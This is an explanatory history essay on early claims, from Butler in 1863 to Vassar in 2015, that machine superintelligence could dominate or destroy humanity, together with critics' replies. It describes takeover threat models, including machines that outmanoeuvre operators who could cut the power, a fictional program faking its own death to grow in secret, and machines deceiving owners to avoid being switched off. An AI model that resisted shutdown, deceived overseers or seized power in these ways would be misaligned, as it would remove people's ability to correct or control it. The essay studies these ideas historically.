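# Early statements that artificial general intelligence could end humanity, and how they framed the problem

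## Who made the early statements, when, and to whom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as a human. Between the 1950s and the early 2010s, when nobody had built one, a few scientists, philosophers and self-taught writers said in print that AGI, or the more capable machines that would follow it, could displace or destroy humanity. Later writers quote four of them especially often. Kevin Warwick was a professor of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things) at the University of Reading in England. Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who spent most of his career at Oxford. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer, taught himself the subject and co-founded the Singularity Institute, an organisation devoted to it. Michael Vassar was later the institute's president.

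Warwick wrote for newspaper readers and Bostrom for academic philosophers. Yudkowsky first wrote for a mailing list. Vassar addressed donors, and later viewers of a short online video.

### The vocabulary

Most of the warnings predate the phrase "artificial general intelligence". In the 1990s, Warwick wrote of "intelligent machines". By the time James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) brought the argument to general readers, writers had settled on "AGI" for a machine at the human level and "artificial superintelligence" for whatever comes after it. Most of the early statements are about superintelligence, although a few people thought that machines merely as clever as humans would be dangerous enough.

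The standard definition of superintelligence comes from *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), which applies the word to any intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from scientific creativity to wisdom and social skills. A superintelligence could be a single computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. The statistician I. J. Good had earlier called much the same idea an "ultraintelligent machine".

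### The predecessors

None of the four was first. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, and the volunteer-written Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* between them date the main forerunners:

- Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published "Darwin among the Machines" in June 1863.
- Alan Turing, the mathematician and wartime codebreaker, said in 1951 that machines would probably take control at some stage.
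- Good, who had worked with Turing on the German codes, described machines designing better machines in 1959, and in 1965 gave the process its name, "intelligence explosion".
- Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" on 6 May 1960.
- Hans Moravec, a roboticist, published *Mind Children* in 1988.
- Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, published "The Coming Technological Singularity" in 1993. The singularity of his title is the point past which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible to extrapolate.

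### Warwick and the newspapers

Warwick came to the question from engineering. He was born in Coventry in 1954. He told Abram (2019), in *Professor Kevin Warwick*, that he left school at sixteen and spent six years in telephone exchanges, first as an apprentice and then as a technician. He learned physics from an 800-page library book during his coffee breaks, which got him into Aston University. He then earned a doctorate at Imperial College London and later took the chair at Reading.

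In September 1995 Warwick spoke at the meeting of the British Association, a body that brings science to the public. Steve Connor reported the talk in the Independent, in *Machines 'could take over planet'* (1995). According to his report, Warwick said that a machine life form able to out-think humans could begin to take over by the end of the next century. Warwick's book *March of the Machines* went on sale on 6 March 1997. The next day his best-known piece of journalism, *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), ran in the Times Higher Education, a weekly for university staff. It argues largely by analogy, using dinosaurs, chess and the impossibility of switching off the Internet. In August 1998 he had a radio transmitter implanted in his arm, and the press called him "Captain Cyborg" from then on. Salon (1999) described him as the futurist the British news media were most likely to quote.

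### The extropians list

Bostrom and Yudkowsky instead came to the subject through the extropians mailing list, an email discussion group for people who expected technology to transform the human condition and mostly looked forward to it. Extropianism was a Californian variety of transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to extend their capacities and their lives. Its professed principles included "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism". According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Muehlhauser dates the mailing list to 1991.

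Bostrom joined in 1995, and Yudkowsky was posting as a teenager in the same years. The economist Robin Hanson, who later became Yudkowsky's main debating opponent, was another regular. In a later comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More named Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the participants. Bostrom said that the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly", but that at their best the discussions were well ahead of anything in books or journals.

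In October 1997 a Dutch subscriber asked how extropianism differed from transhumanism. Bostrom, posting from the London School of Economics, answered that extropians also held a political doctrine, something like anarcho-capitalism, so every extropian was a transhumanist but not the other way round. More (1997) objected on 2 November that the extropian principles had never included libertarianism, and thanked Bostrom for retracting part of the point. Bostrom had also mentioned in his October message that he was about to meet the philosopher David Pearce to plan a transhumanist association in Britain. Early in 1998 they founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make the movement more academically respectable and to free it from what critics called its "cultishness".

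The people who would become best known for warning about superintelligence met on a mailing list where people welcomed the prospect. It is harder to establish how far their arguments also originated there. Muehlhauser wrote that subscribers had agreed to keep the discussions from before 1998 private. A reader pointed out that the archive he had posted also held messages from 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser conceded that he had probably got the year wrong. Either way, the discussions from the first half of the 1990s are mostly unavailable, so claims about who first raised an idea on the list rest on memory.

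### Bostrom and the philosophers

Bostrom, born in 1973, received his doctorate from the London School of Economics in 2000. In 2005 he became the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale threats to humanity until it closed in 2024. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) attributed his standing to the order he brought to ideas that might otherwise never have left the "half-crazy Internet ecosystem where they formed".

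His 1998 paper is a fair example of that order. He wrote it in 1997, the year of Warwick's book, and published it in a journal of futures studies; a philosophy journal reprinted it in 2006. It argues that superhuman AI could well arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, based partly on an estimate of the brain's computing power. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5 × 10³ synapses, and each synapse carries about 10² signals a second of perhaps 5 bits each. Multiplying these gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. Bostrom treated this as close to an upper bound, because the brain seems to duplicate much of its own work, and compared it with Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴, scaled up from the computation needed to imitate the retina. He calculated that if processor speeds kept doubling every twelve to eighteen months, the fastest supercomputer would reach the low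 figure between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between roughly 2015 and 2024. He said that hardware was only half the problem and went on to discuss where the software might come from. Unlike a comparison with dinosaurs, his argument had steps that a reader could check and dispute one by one.

### Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky, born in September 1979, had no formal education after high school. He wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, when he was seventeen, and a design document, "Coding a Transhuman AI", in 1998. The first message on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and related subjects, dates from February 2000. The list became his circle's main forum.

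Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The purpose it declared on its tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence designed to have goals that are good for humans. Sometime between 2000 and 2003, he came to realise that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, but the institute's official purpose changed more slowly. The word "safe" was added in 2007, and by 2010 the purpose included improving the odds that humanity survives future technology. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) also describes a shift from trying to create advanced AI towards the safety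 problems it would pose, and adds that nobody can say exactly when it happened.

The institute later gained funding and a wider audience. The investor Peter Thiel matched donations of up to $100,000 over the winter of 2005–2006, and the institute held its first annual Singularity Summit at Stanford in May 2006. In February 2009, Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning through which the institute also recruited. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, and most writing since then uses that name even for the early years.

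### Vassar, the donors and the camera

Vassar took over as president in early 2009. He had a degree in biochemistry and an MBA, had served in the Peace Corps in Kazakhstan, and came from an online music-licensing firm he had founded. In his letter of 16 February 2009, MIRI's *Introducing Myself*, he asked "prospective volunteers, donors, and aspiring researchers" to contact him, and promised them research on the safety of advanced AI and a survey of expert opinion about timelines and risks. He also described himself as a supporter since the founding. Barrat gives a slightly different account in the chapter that the newspaper Greater Kashmir reprinted as *Looking into the Future*. He writes that Vassar was still weighing the dangers of nanotechnology until 2003, when he met Yudkowsky after years of reading him online.

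Vassar held the post until January 2012, according to Edge's *Michael Vassar*, and left to start a medical research company. The two statements people remember him for became public later. One is in Barrat's book, published in October 2013, which still calls him the institute's president. The other is from Big Think's *Better-Than-Human AI Would Undoubtedly Eradicate Us, with Michael Vassar*, a video interview dated 24 February 2015.

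Scientific American's review of Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* said that the argument had until then been confined mainly to science fiction and "a small circle of scholars and enthusiasts". The reviewer disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI. His description fits Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Vassar well enough, but Warwick had been presenting a version of the argument to British newspaper readers since 1995.

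### Why "early" has no sharp boundary

This report includes a statement from 2015 because the ideas in it are much older. Muehlhauser, who had succeeded Vassar as head of the institute, listed each significant new idea about AI as a potential catastrophe in the order it appeared. He stopped at 1993 because the number of new ideas per decade rose quickly after that. Nearly all the parts of the later argument had appeared by then. A 1966 book by Maxwell Cade describes nations racing to hand their decisions to thinking machines for fear of being dominated by rivals who already have. Good explained in 1970 that being ready to cut the power would not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. In the 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, a program fakes its own death so it can grow in secret.

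The timeline collects anticipations, so it makes past opinion look more uniform than it was. One reader complained that it was cherry-picked and left out the sceptics. Muehlhauser asked for any criticism published before 1993, and the reader offered none. The timeline also applies newer terms to old stories, labelling a 1947 novelette about over-protective robots with a concept that Bostrom named decades later, and it omits Wiener's 1960 article. These problems don't change the main finding, that many people developed the ideas over many decades. Muehlhauser told another reader that he hoped the history would reduce "unwarranted hero worship".

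Historians divide this history at different dates. Burden et al. put one break around 2000, when loose speculation gave way to arguments from decision theory, and another in 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared. Timelines puts the breaks at 2000 and 2013. Vassar said in the Big Think video that practically everything in *Superintelligence* had been worked out ten years before it appeared, which would make his own statements late restatements of an early argument.

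| Speaker | Year | Venue | Idea stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | 1863 | Newspaper, New Zealand | Machines will come to hold supremacy over humans |
| Turing | 1951 | Talk | Thinking machines would soon outstrip humans and take control |
| Good | 1959 | Research lecture | Machines that design better machines could bring utopia or extermination |
| Wiener | 1960 | Journal article | A machine may pursue a badly chosen purpose before people can correct it |
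| Good | 1965 | Academic paper | The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans need make, if it stays controllable |
| Moravec | 1988 | Book | Intelligent machines threaten human existence, yet humans must build them |
| Vinge | 1993 | Symposium paper | Superhuman machines could not be confined, and human extinction is possible |
| Warwick | 1997 | Newspaper article and book | Machines will surpass humans and rule them |
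| Bostrom | 1998 | Journal article | Superintelligence could arrive by about 2033 |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | Online book, *Creating Friendly AI* | Designers must build good goals into a self-improving AI |
| Bostrom | 2003 | Academic paper | A superintelligence told to make paperclips could use up the Earth |
| Yudkowsky | 2008 | Chapter in an Oxford volume | An AI could destroy people without hating them |
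| Vassar | 2013 | Interview in Barrat's book | AGI calls for more caution than Ebola or plutonium |
| Vassar | 2015 | Online video | Without due caution, AGI makes human extinction all but certain |

### Framing

The entries in the table differ in the danger they describe as well as in date. Some concern extinction, the death of all humans. Others concern takeover, in which machines hold the decisive power and humans may live on under them. Bostrom's wider term, existential risk, also covers a future in which humanity survives but permanently loses most of its potential. The danger described is one part of a statement's framing, along with who or what is responsible for it and what would count as a remedy.

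Butler, Good and Moravec all thought that machines might supplant humanity, but they disagreed about what to do. Butler wanted to destroy every machine. In 1959, Good thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Moravec wanted to press ahead because he thought a virus or an asteroid would eventually destroy a culture that had stopped growing.

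## The claim that machines will replace humans as the dominant species

In his article of 7 March 1997, Warwick told university staff that humans would soon lose their place as the dominant species on Earth because they were "bringing the human end game forward at an alarming rate". He mentioned genetics, cloning and a killer disease as possible causes, but settled on machines, which he said would pass humans in intelligence and rule them. He told readers to prepare for "a life of slavery, with human farms and maybe even human pets". In this prediction, machines take over and humans survive as livestock.

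In 1998 Warwick reissued his book *March of the Machines*, slightly revised, as *In the Mind of the Machine*. The second chapter is set in 2050, when machines keep many humans as labourers because humans can follow simple orders, cross rough ground and climb into awkward spaces. The machines castrate them and trim their brains to remove anger, depression and abstract thought. A labourer starts at twelve, works almost sixteen hours a day, sleeps in a barely heated camp and is usually worn out by 27 or 28, when the machines send him to the incinerator. A few wild humans live underground to escape gassing. Reviewing the book for the journal Kybernetes, Andrew (1999) described the chapter as a worst case and noted that Warwick later suggests machines might hunt humans for sport.

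The extropians discussed Warwick too. In October 1999, Yudkowsky, then twenty, wrote that he would not fear the outcome if all humanity could face "the creation of transhuman intelligence with Warwick's sense of enthusiasm". Jim Fehlinger, who had ordered the book from Britain, replied by typing out the passages about the camps.

### Butler, Turing and de Garis

Butler made most of Warwick's argument in 1863, before there were computers. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, he asked what creature would be "man's next successor in the supremacy of the earth", and answered that people were building it themselves. With no thinking machine to cite, he pointed to the growing "self-regulating, self-acting power" of machinery, which he thought would do for machines what intellect had done for humans.

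Butler expected machines to be gentler masters, with humans becoming to them what the horse and the dog are to us. He thought humans would probably be better off, because machines would need people to fuel them, repair them and build new ones. He still ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and wrote that any objection that this was impossible would prove that human servitude had already begun.

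Butler's view soon changed. By 1865 he was describing machines as extensions of the human body, and in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) they were parasites living off people's preference for material comfort, as Taylor and Dorin recount in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*. They reviewed writing about self-reproducing and evolving machines from the 1860s to the 1950s and found that takeover by machines was the most prominent theme.

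Turing applied the question to actual computers. In a BBC talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he said that if a machine can think, "it might think more intelligently than we do". He thought people would feel greatly humbled as a species even if they kept the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us, which troubles nobody because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines, if it came at all, would almost certainly arrive within the next millennium. In another talk that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he predicted that machines would "take control" and referred to Butler's *Erewhon*.

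Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains, predicted in *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989) that the question of who or what is to be the dominant species would probably be the main issue in twenty-first-century global politics. He called the future machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and asked for a world conference about them.

By 2008, in the conference paper *The Artilect War*, he was calling the issue "species dominance" and mainly feared a war among humans. In the paper, "Cosmists" want to build artilects, "Terrans" want to prevent it, and "Cyborgs" want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. The Terrans conclude that they must strike before the artilects exist. The Cosmists anticipate this and arm themselves, and the war kills billions.

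De Garis estimated the death toll by extending a curve of deaths in major wars from Napoleon's time to the late twenty-first century, which is weak evidence because war deaths need not follow a curve. His figure for an artilect's mental capacity is also weak evidence. He estimated that a brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits a second and that a handheld device storing one bit per atom could process 10⁴⁰, a factor of 10²⁴ more. But he also wrote that the supercomputers of his day were close to the brain's rate and still far from intelligent by human standards. His strategic reasoning is stronger, since a group that expects to be helpless later does have a motive to attack early. When he asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination, they usually split about evenly. De Garis was directing a project in China to build an artificial brain out of 15,000 evolved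 neural-network modules.

Some people who expected machines to displace humans did not mind. In its headline for a 1995 interview with Moravec, Wired wrote that robots would become the dominant form of life on Earth but would love us, according to Elon University's archive of predictions.

### The argument step by step

Warwick gave his shortest version to an interviewer, Roy Christopher, in *Kevin Warwick*. Humans owe their dominant position to intelligence, he said, "coupled with the power to do something about it". Anything that exceeds us in both will therefore probably end up in charge. Together with the 1997 article, this gives the following argument:

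1. Humans dominate the Earth because they are the most intelligent beings on it.
2. Machines will become more intelligent than humans.
3. The more intelligent party dominates the less intelligent one.
4. Therefore machines will dominate humans.

Warwick's conclusion follows from his premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. He stated the end of human dominance as a fact in the article but told Christopher only that it was likely. The interview version of the argument requires the machines to be more powerful as well as more intelligent, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

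### Why humans dominate

Warwick argued that humans' advantage over other animals must be intelligence, since many animals are stronger or faster than we are.

That leaves out a good deal, because even a clever human dominates very little alone. For most of the roughly 300,000 years that our species has existed, people with brains about the size of ours lived in small, scattered bands. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago. In between, the main changes were in the knowledge and tools that people passed on and the size of the groups in which they cooperated.

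A defender of Warwick can accept all this and reply that other animals never built up such a stock, presumably because they lacked the intelligence for it, and that machines may be better than humans at sharing what they learn. Warwick's department demonstrated such sharing on a small scale with its wheeled robots, called the Seven Dwarfs. One of them learned to move around a pen in Reading, then used the Internet to train a robot in Buffalo, New York, to do the same. Salon reported that this earned a place in the Guinness Book of World Records, and that Warwick called it a fairly simple demonstration. One trained program can now run as thousands of identical copies, which no human teacher can match.

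A dominant species can also depend on the species it dominates. Andrew pointed out that humans are dominant, at least in their own eyes, but rely on algae and microorganisms to keep the planet habitable. Machines could likewise become dominant and still depend on what they dominate.

### Machines more intelligent than humans

Warwick expected machines to overtake humans mainly because they have physical advantages. They calculate faster, remember more, and can sense ultrasound, infrared and X-rays. A network of computers can also keep growing, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. According to Connor, Warwick also told the British Association in 1995 that no scientific or mathematical theory ruled out a life form more intelligent than humans.

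None of this shows that machines could think, but Turing had a better argument that they could. With enough storage and speed, a digital computer can imitate any machine whose behaviour can in principle be calculated. If the brain is a machine of that kind, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Turing said that people could reasonably challenge each of these assumptions. He guessed that imitating a brain would take a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, and admitted that nobody knew how to write the program.

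Many sceptics in the 1990s accepted that machines could in principle overtake people intellectually but doubted that it would happen in practice. In a Cambridge talk five months after Warwick's article, titled *AI is possible .. but AI won't happen*, Humphrys (1997) recalled how the first enthusiasts had expected a race of intelligent machines within years. Andrew thought Warwick underestimated how flexible biological adaptation is compared with anything machines had shown. These were fair readings of the evidence then, but they have turned out to be poor predictions, and the claim that machines can overtake people intellectually is now the best supported part of the argument.

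### From intelligence to power

The most careful early reply to Warwick was *How to Avoid a Robot Takeover*, by Whitby and Oliver (2000) of the University of Sussex. They concluded that his scenario was possible but neither inevitable nor probable. Their main objection was that intelligence does not necessarily lead to power, since the most intelligent people do not rule human societies and never have. They suggested that academics who equate political power with cognitive ability are showing an understandable hubris.

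The best answer is that people differ little in intelligence. A professor and a president have much the same kind of brain, so luck, family and ambition can easily decide which of them holds office. The gap between humans and other apes is far larger, and ambition could not overcome it. Campanella (2024) compared humans with gorillas, which share almost 98% of our genes but were pushed to the margins by the evolution of a physically weaker but cleverer relative.

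How well this answer works depends on what "intelligence" includes. If it means calculation, memory and logic, the advantages Warwick often listed, then Whitby and Oliver are right. As of late 2026, some programs are better at mathematics than almost everyone who uses them, but this has not given them authority over anyone. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also includes social skills, which would cover persuading, bargaining and judging character. An intellect far ahead of us in all of these would be much harder to keep out of power. But the wider the definition, the less informative the premise becomes. Andrew noticed that Warwick mostly equated intelligence with the power to dominate. This makes it trivially true that the more intelligent party dominates, but much harder to show that machines will become more intelligent than humans. Whitby and Oliver denied that humans and machines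 could be placed on a single scale of intelligence.

Whitby and Oliver also considered a more ambitious objection by the British social scientist Perri 6, who argued that a takeover by machines was incoherent. To gain power, machines would need vast real-world knowledge, sound judgement and the ability to act together. Purely rational agents find it harder to cooperate than agents who share a culture, so the machines would have to become something like persons and full members of human society. Their rise would then look like an ordinary transfer of power within that society. Whitby and Oliver replied that machines could still obtain expensive knowledge, and that experiments with cooperating programs suggested machines might learn to act together without becoming persons. Their reply has grown stronger, at least about knowledge, because language models have since acquired much of theirs by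 training on enormous quantities of human writing, at a cost that large companies could afford.

Warwick compared a machine with an isolated human brain. Andrew objected that the relevant contest would be between a breakaway group of machines and humans working with the machines that remained loyal, which makes a takeover look less likely. This is a good point, but it depends on the loyal machines being about as capable as the breakaway ones and staying loyal. If both groups are copies of the same program, whatever made one group defect may also be present in the other.

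### The missing motive

Joanna Bryson and Phil Kime, then at the University of Edinburgh, replied mainly that a machine able to dominate humans might not want to. They begin with a 1995 workshop at Tufts University where scientists and journalists imagined machines making all critical decisions, and agreed that the machines would inevitably decide humanity was not worth supporting. When the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested that this might not happen, someone called him "conservative".

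Bryson and Kime, in *Just Another Artifact* (1998), explained such fears by the way people form moral attachments. They argued that we feel obligations towards whatever we identify with. We have long distinguished ourselves from animals by language, mathematics and reason, so when a machine displays one of these, we over-identify with it and assume that it has the rest of human psychology, including the desire for power. But they wrote that "aspects of cognition do not automatically come with others", and that the human combination is a product of millions of years of evolution. A calculator does sums that we cannot but has no desires, and IBM's chess computer beat most humans without any representation of human society in its program.

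Warwick was open to this criticism. John Durant, who reviewed *March of the Machines* for the New Statesman, cited a passage in which Warwick suggests that IBM's Deep Blue let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match after showing him in the first game who was the better player. The forecast of slavery has the same weakness. In 1995 Warwick argued that we cannot rely on robots to be generous to less intelligent creatures when we ourselves are not. This is a reason not to count on their kindness, but it gives no reason to expect them to put humans in camps. Butler started from the same comparison with domestic animals and concluded that machines would treat humans kindly.

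Explaining why people hold a belief does not show that the belief is false, however. One of several replies to the substance is that machines could acquire a goal of survival without anybody intending it. Whitby and Oliver wrote that Warwick cited no factor except intelligence. This is not quite fair, because by Andrew's account Warwick saw the danger in machines that are given a goal of self-preservation or evolve one, such as autonomous weapons and the networks that trade on stock markets too fast for human checks. If machines vary and copy themselves, those that avoid being switched off will become more common. But Butler had noticed that people keep the machines that are useful to them, much as they bred dogs, and that this selects among machines as natural selection does among animals. Selection favours machines that survive in ways that harm humans only where machines can deceive their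 owners or multiply without them.

Bryson and Kime also mention Tierra, a simulation in which programs compete for computer resources, and the Internet worm of the 1980s, which disabled many machines because a mistake made it copy itself repeatedly on the same computer. They wrote, correctly, that the worm no more intended this than a bomb intends to destroy a city. Their own example therefore shows that a program can do large-scale damage without any desire. Yudkowsky and Bostrom later built a different argument on this possibility.

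Bryson and Kime also relied on the premise that AI programs are artifacts that humans design and control. Turing had already seen a problem with this premise when he said that a machine does only what we order it to do, but we need not know the consequences of our orders, just as someone can plant a seed without understanding germination. His point applies better to present systems than to those of 1998, because engineers train language models and then test them to find out what they have learned. These models learn from human writing, including writing that expresses ambition and jealousy, so it is now less safe to assume that a machine can have language without any of the traits that normally accompany it in people.

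Conflict would also require humans and machines to need the same things. Prospect's *Lock up your laptops* drew on ecology, where species in different niches can coexist, but when two compete for the same niche, one usually ousts the other. Machines need electricity, metals and land but not food or air, so their needs only partly overlap with those of humans. They also depend on humans. Butler thought machines would need humans until they could reproduce by themselves. The climax of Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* relies on this dependence, as the besieged humans have only the formula for making more robots to bargain with. In 2026, people still mine the materials, run the power stations and staff the chip factories. Any machine that wanted to survive would therefore be unwise to kill or enslave them, but this protection disappears once robots can do the work.

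### Three kinds of domination

Whitby and Oliver's most useful contribution was to distinguish three scenarios that the word "takeover" can describe. In tyranny, machines exert direct power over people against their will, as in Warwick's 2050. In cultural reliance, people let themselves become dependent on machines because they care more about comfort than control, and may surrender power more or less willingly. In co-evolution, humans and machines change together until one might speak of domination, though by then humans may be so different that prediction is worthless.

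They also distinguished between machines surpassing humans and machines taking control of them. Machines could surpass humans in every respect and still leave them alone, for example by forming a separate culture that avoids contact. Anyone who still minded would be worried about human superiority rather than human safety. Turing's remark about humiliation expresses this kind of worry, because it describes a loss of rank that would occur even if people kept control.

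The distinction weakens the dominance argument, since the second premise supports only overtaking. Overtaking could still make a takeover easier. Whitby and Oliver were confident because they thought any of the three outcomes would require humans to make "a relatively large number of clearly mistaken choices". This is the weakest part of their paper, because each choice can look sensible to the person making it. In Warwick's article, for example, a country fears that an enemy might install a defence system that fires without human approval, so it installs one itself. Each side then needs its system to be the more intelligent one, and neither dares to switch its own off, even though no machine is seeking power. Andrew doubted that a deliberate takeover was imminent, but he thought people quite capable of persisting in a disastrous course while nominally in control, especially if the benefits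 came before the harm.

Warwick thought such a war would be a chess game for machines, with humans as the pawns. Whitby and Oliver considered chess a bad model because it has a closed board, fixed rules and players who want to win. They argued that the more the world differs from chess, the less likely a takeover becomes. They therefore advised against connecting intelligent machines to the world without good reason, letting success depend on one type of intelligence, and giving the machines any need or desire to play. People have since disregarded much of the advice about connection. By 2026, companies and individuals routinely let AI programs browse the Internet, run code and act on their accounts, because the programs are more useful that way. This is a step towards cultural reliance, a possibility that Whitby and Oliver mostly left aside for lack of space.

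Warwick proposed that humans join the machines. He told Salon that implants linking brains to computers might let humans keep up, and called it "a race against time". Whitby and Oliver worried that takeover would become more likely as intelligent devices spread everywhere, and remarked, a little mischievously, that implanting technology is one of the best ways to make sure it is always with you. An implant would raise human ability only if the connection carried enough information, and the one Warwick wore for nine days in 1998 did little more than identify him to sensors in a building. De Garis also foresaw a political difficulty, because his Terrans would see no difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect.

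### Warwick's forecasts

Warwick attached dates to his claims, which makes part of his case testable, but the dates varied. The jacket of *March of the Machines* (1997) said there would be robots with the brain power of cats within five years, and robots more intelligent than humans in ten to fifty. The publisher's description gives only the ten-year figure, saying that robots "could be" as intelligent as humans by then. According to Tech Monitor, he told a British Association conference that this could happen within fifteen years. The Irish Times' *Futurist says we may be gone for our chips* reports that he came to Cork to say that science would be able to make intelligent robots within ten years, and that within another decade the robots would have assumed their own intelligence.

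| Date of forecast | What Warwick or his publisher expected | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1995 | A computer that matches some human thinking abilities | By 2045 | Met early |
| March 1997 | Robots with the brain power of a cat | 2002 | Missed |
| March 1997 | Robots more intelligent than humans | 2007 to 2047 | Early date missed; software far ahead of robot bodies |
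| 1998 | Machines in control, humans in labour camps | 2050 | Not yet due |
| October 1999 | Computer brains with at least roughly human power | 2019 to 2029 | Largely met by software |

The forecast about cats was wrong even if "brain power" means only computing speed. Moravec's estimate for a human brain was 10¹⁴ operations a second. A cat's brain weighs about a fiftieth as much, so scaling by weight gives about 2 × 10¹² for a cat. Ordinary graphics cards reached that speed around 2009, seven years later than forecast, and even then nobody could make one behave like a cat.

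Software has come much closer to Warwick's expectations. By the end of 2026, AI programs had proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. They were writing most of the code at the leading companies that develop them, and often completed programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The estimate of twenty to thirty years that Warwick gave Salon in 1999 looks good, given that many of his colleagues at the time expected nothing of the kind. He deserves only moderate credit for it, because he also gave estimates of ten years, fifteen years and up to fifty years, and one of them was likely to be right.

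Although driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities and two-legged robots can run and turn somersaults, no robot can do all that a cat does when it jumps onto a shelf it has never seen, catches a moving animal and feeds itself for years without a technician. Part of the reason is that programs could learn language and mathematics from existing text, while a robot has to gather much of its experience at the speed of the physical world, or in simulations that leave things out. Warwick had expected machine intelligence to grow out of learning robots like the Seven Dwarfs, but the largest advances came from programs without bodies.

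The camps he describes in 2050 fit this pattern better than his forecasts do. In that chapter, the machines keep human labourers because people are still better at crossing rough ground and climbing into awkward places.

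## The claim that a machine could destroy humanity without hating it

Warwick described hostile machines, and his critics asked why a machine would want to rule anybody. Another line of argument avoids that question by assuming the machine has no feelings about humans. The machine pursues the goal its builders gave it, and people die because the goal takes no account of them. The best-known version is in Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008). He wrote that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that humans are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

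The sentence follows a scenario in which an AI has acquired molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, and could rearrange all the matter in the solar system. Yudkowsky argued that this would kill us unless the AI chose the new arrangement partly for its effect on living things. Readers who doubt the nanotechnology may also doubt the sentence, because a machine that cannot take people apart has little use for their atoms. But the same argument can be made about land, metal or electricity. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, argues under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice" that people need scarce resources to stay alive and a powerful machine may have other uses for those resources.

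### Wiener's literal-minded machines

Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) already contains half of this idea. Wiener wanted to refute the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and he used a checkers program as evidence. The simplest game-playing programs give fixed weights to features such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and choose the move with the highest total. A learning program periodically analyzes its past games and calculates which weights would have best matched the wins. After ten to twenty hours of this, the checkers program could beat the person who had programmed it.

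Wiener thought such machines dangerous mainly because they were fast. To avert a disaster, people must be able to change the machine's course and find out in time that they should. He compared people who lack this warning to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they cannot feel where their limbs are. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that has learned from war games when to launch missiles might win on points at the cost of the country's survival, if the rules of the game differ from what the country wants.

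Wiener found the same pattern in stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener concluded that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

This puts the fault in the instructions rather than in the machine's character. Wiener had not entirely given up the older picture, though. In the same article he compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman owners, and wrote that the catastrophe Butler had foreseen was coming nearer. His examples are also modest. The bottle factory takes nothing from anyone else and ruins its owner only because he is slow to notice.

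### Minsky on delegated wishes

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, returned to the fairy tales in his 1984 afterword to Vinge's story *True Names*. He predicted that programmers would stop specifying every step and instead express their wishes to "intention-understanding programs". He warned that if we let a servant choose the means, we may discover too late that it has misread the goal. He added that once programs can improve themselves, a small, careless design mistake would be enough for them to put their goals ahead of ours.

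Minsky also warned that people deceive themselves when they think they know what they want and merely cannot express it clearly. He thought that nobody's wishes are so unmixed, and suggested that the first thing to ask a genie would be what one wants most. This is a harder problem than Wiener's, because Wiener assumed that we have a purpose we really desire and that the difficulty is conveying it. If Minsky was right, a machine that reads our intentions perfectly may find several that conflict.

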